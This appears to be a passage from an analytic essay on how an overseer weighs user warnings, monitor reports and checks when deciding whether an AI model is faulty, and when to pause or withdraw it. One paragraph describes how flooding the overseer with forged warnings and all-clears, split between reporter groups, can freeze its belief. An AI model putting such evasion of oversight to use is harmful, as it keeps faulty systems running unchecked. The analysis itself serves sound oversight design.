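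After the quiet spell, the lead is −100, so the fixed rule subtracts 10 from the log-odds. The volume-adaptive rule divides the same lead by 40 and subtracts only 2.5, so it does better here. Both still do badly because they count old all-clears about a system that has changed, and a reset like the jump-detecting market maker's would help either one. The cap limits the monitor's contribution to −0.5, while the users add 10. Cross-group agreement excludes the monitor because it belongs to neither group.

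The balanced flood reverses the ranking of the first two rules, so the fixed rule now does better than the volume-adaptive rule. The forged warnings and all-clears cancel out under the fixed rule, but they raise the volume-adaptive rule's divisor to 1,020, so 100 genuine warnings add less than 0.1. The cross-group agreement rule is unaffected only if the forged reports are evenly mixed across the groups or the overseer leaves new accounts out of both groups. A flooder who could place all the forged warnings in one group and all the all-clears in the other would make the groups appear to disagree, and the belief would stay at 10%.

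A positive check multiplies the odds of a fault by 90, from 1:9 to 10:1, which raises the belief from 10% to 91%. Grouping and capping reaches higher figures in two cases, but only by assuming that the 100 users' errors are independent. If those errors have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 reports are worth about nine independent ones, and on their own they would raise the belief from 10% to only 22%. The check doesn't rely on that assumption, but someone must have time to run it. It also misses one real fault in ten, and after a miss the belief would fall to about 1% unless someone tried a different test.

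### When to act

None of these beliefs tells the overseer what to do, because that also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let M be the cost of a miss (leaving a faulty assistant running) and F the cost of a false alarm (acting against a sound one). If the probability of a fault is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of pM, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Acting is therefore better when

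p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a miss costs $400,000. If pausing a sound assistant for a day costs $100,000, the overseer should pause it once its belief that the assistant is faulty passes 20%. If withdrawing a sound assistant costs $3.6 million, the threshold for withdrawal is 90%. A check that costs $500 and leads to an unnecessary pause 1% of the time is worth running at any belief above about 0.4%, provided the pause prevents the loss when the fault is real.

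So the insider's report justifies a check even at a belief of only 10%. After the quiet spell, the volume-adaptive overseer's belief of 0.9% would also justify a check, but the fixed-rule overseer's 0.0005% would not. The same belief can be used for all three decisions, and by people with different stakes.

An overseer that fears misses can lower its threshold for a particular decision without changing its beliefs, whereas giving warnings extra weight distorts its beliefs more with each warning. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% is equivalent to adding 1.39 to the log-odds once, for that decision. If a warning normally adds 0.1 to the log-odds, doubling its weight adds another 0.1 every time one arrives. Suppose the overseer starts with a belief of 10% and receives 100 warnings and 100 all-clears of equal strength. The evidence cancels out, so the belief should still be 10%, but with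 double weight on warnings it would be 99.96%. Everyone who used that figure for another decision would be relying on the same error.

Community Notes partly combines the two choices, because the penalty on intercepts means a note needs more ratings, as well as better ones, to reach the 0.40 threshold. Laprevotte loosened the threshold and the penalty separately, and compared the notes each change added with an equal number added by the proposed rule. Notes added by lowering the threshold had a favourable share 3.4 percentage points below the proposed rule's. The gap was 10.6 points for notes added by weakening the penalty, which changes how far each rating moves the score. When the rules were applied only after X had locked each note's status, the gaps were 7.9 and 9.7 points, so lowering the threshold had a much smaller advantage over weakening the penalty.
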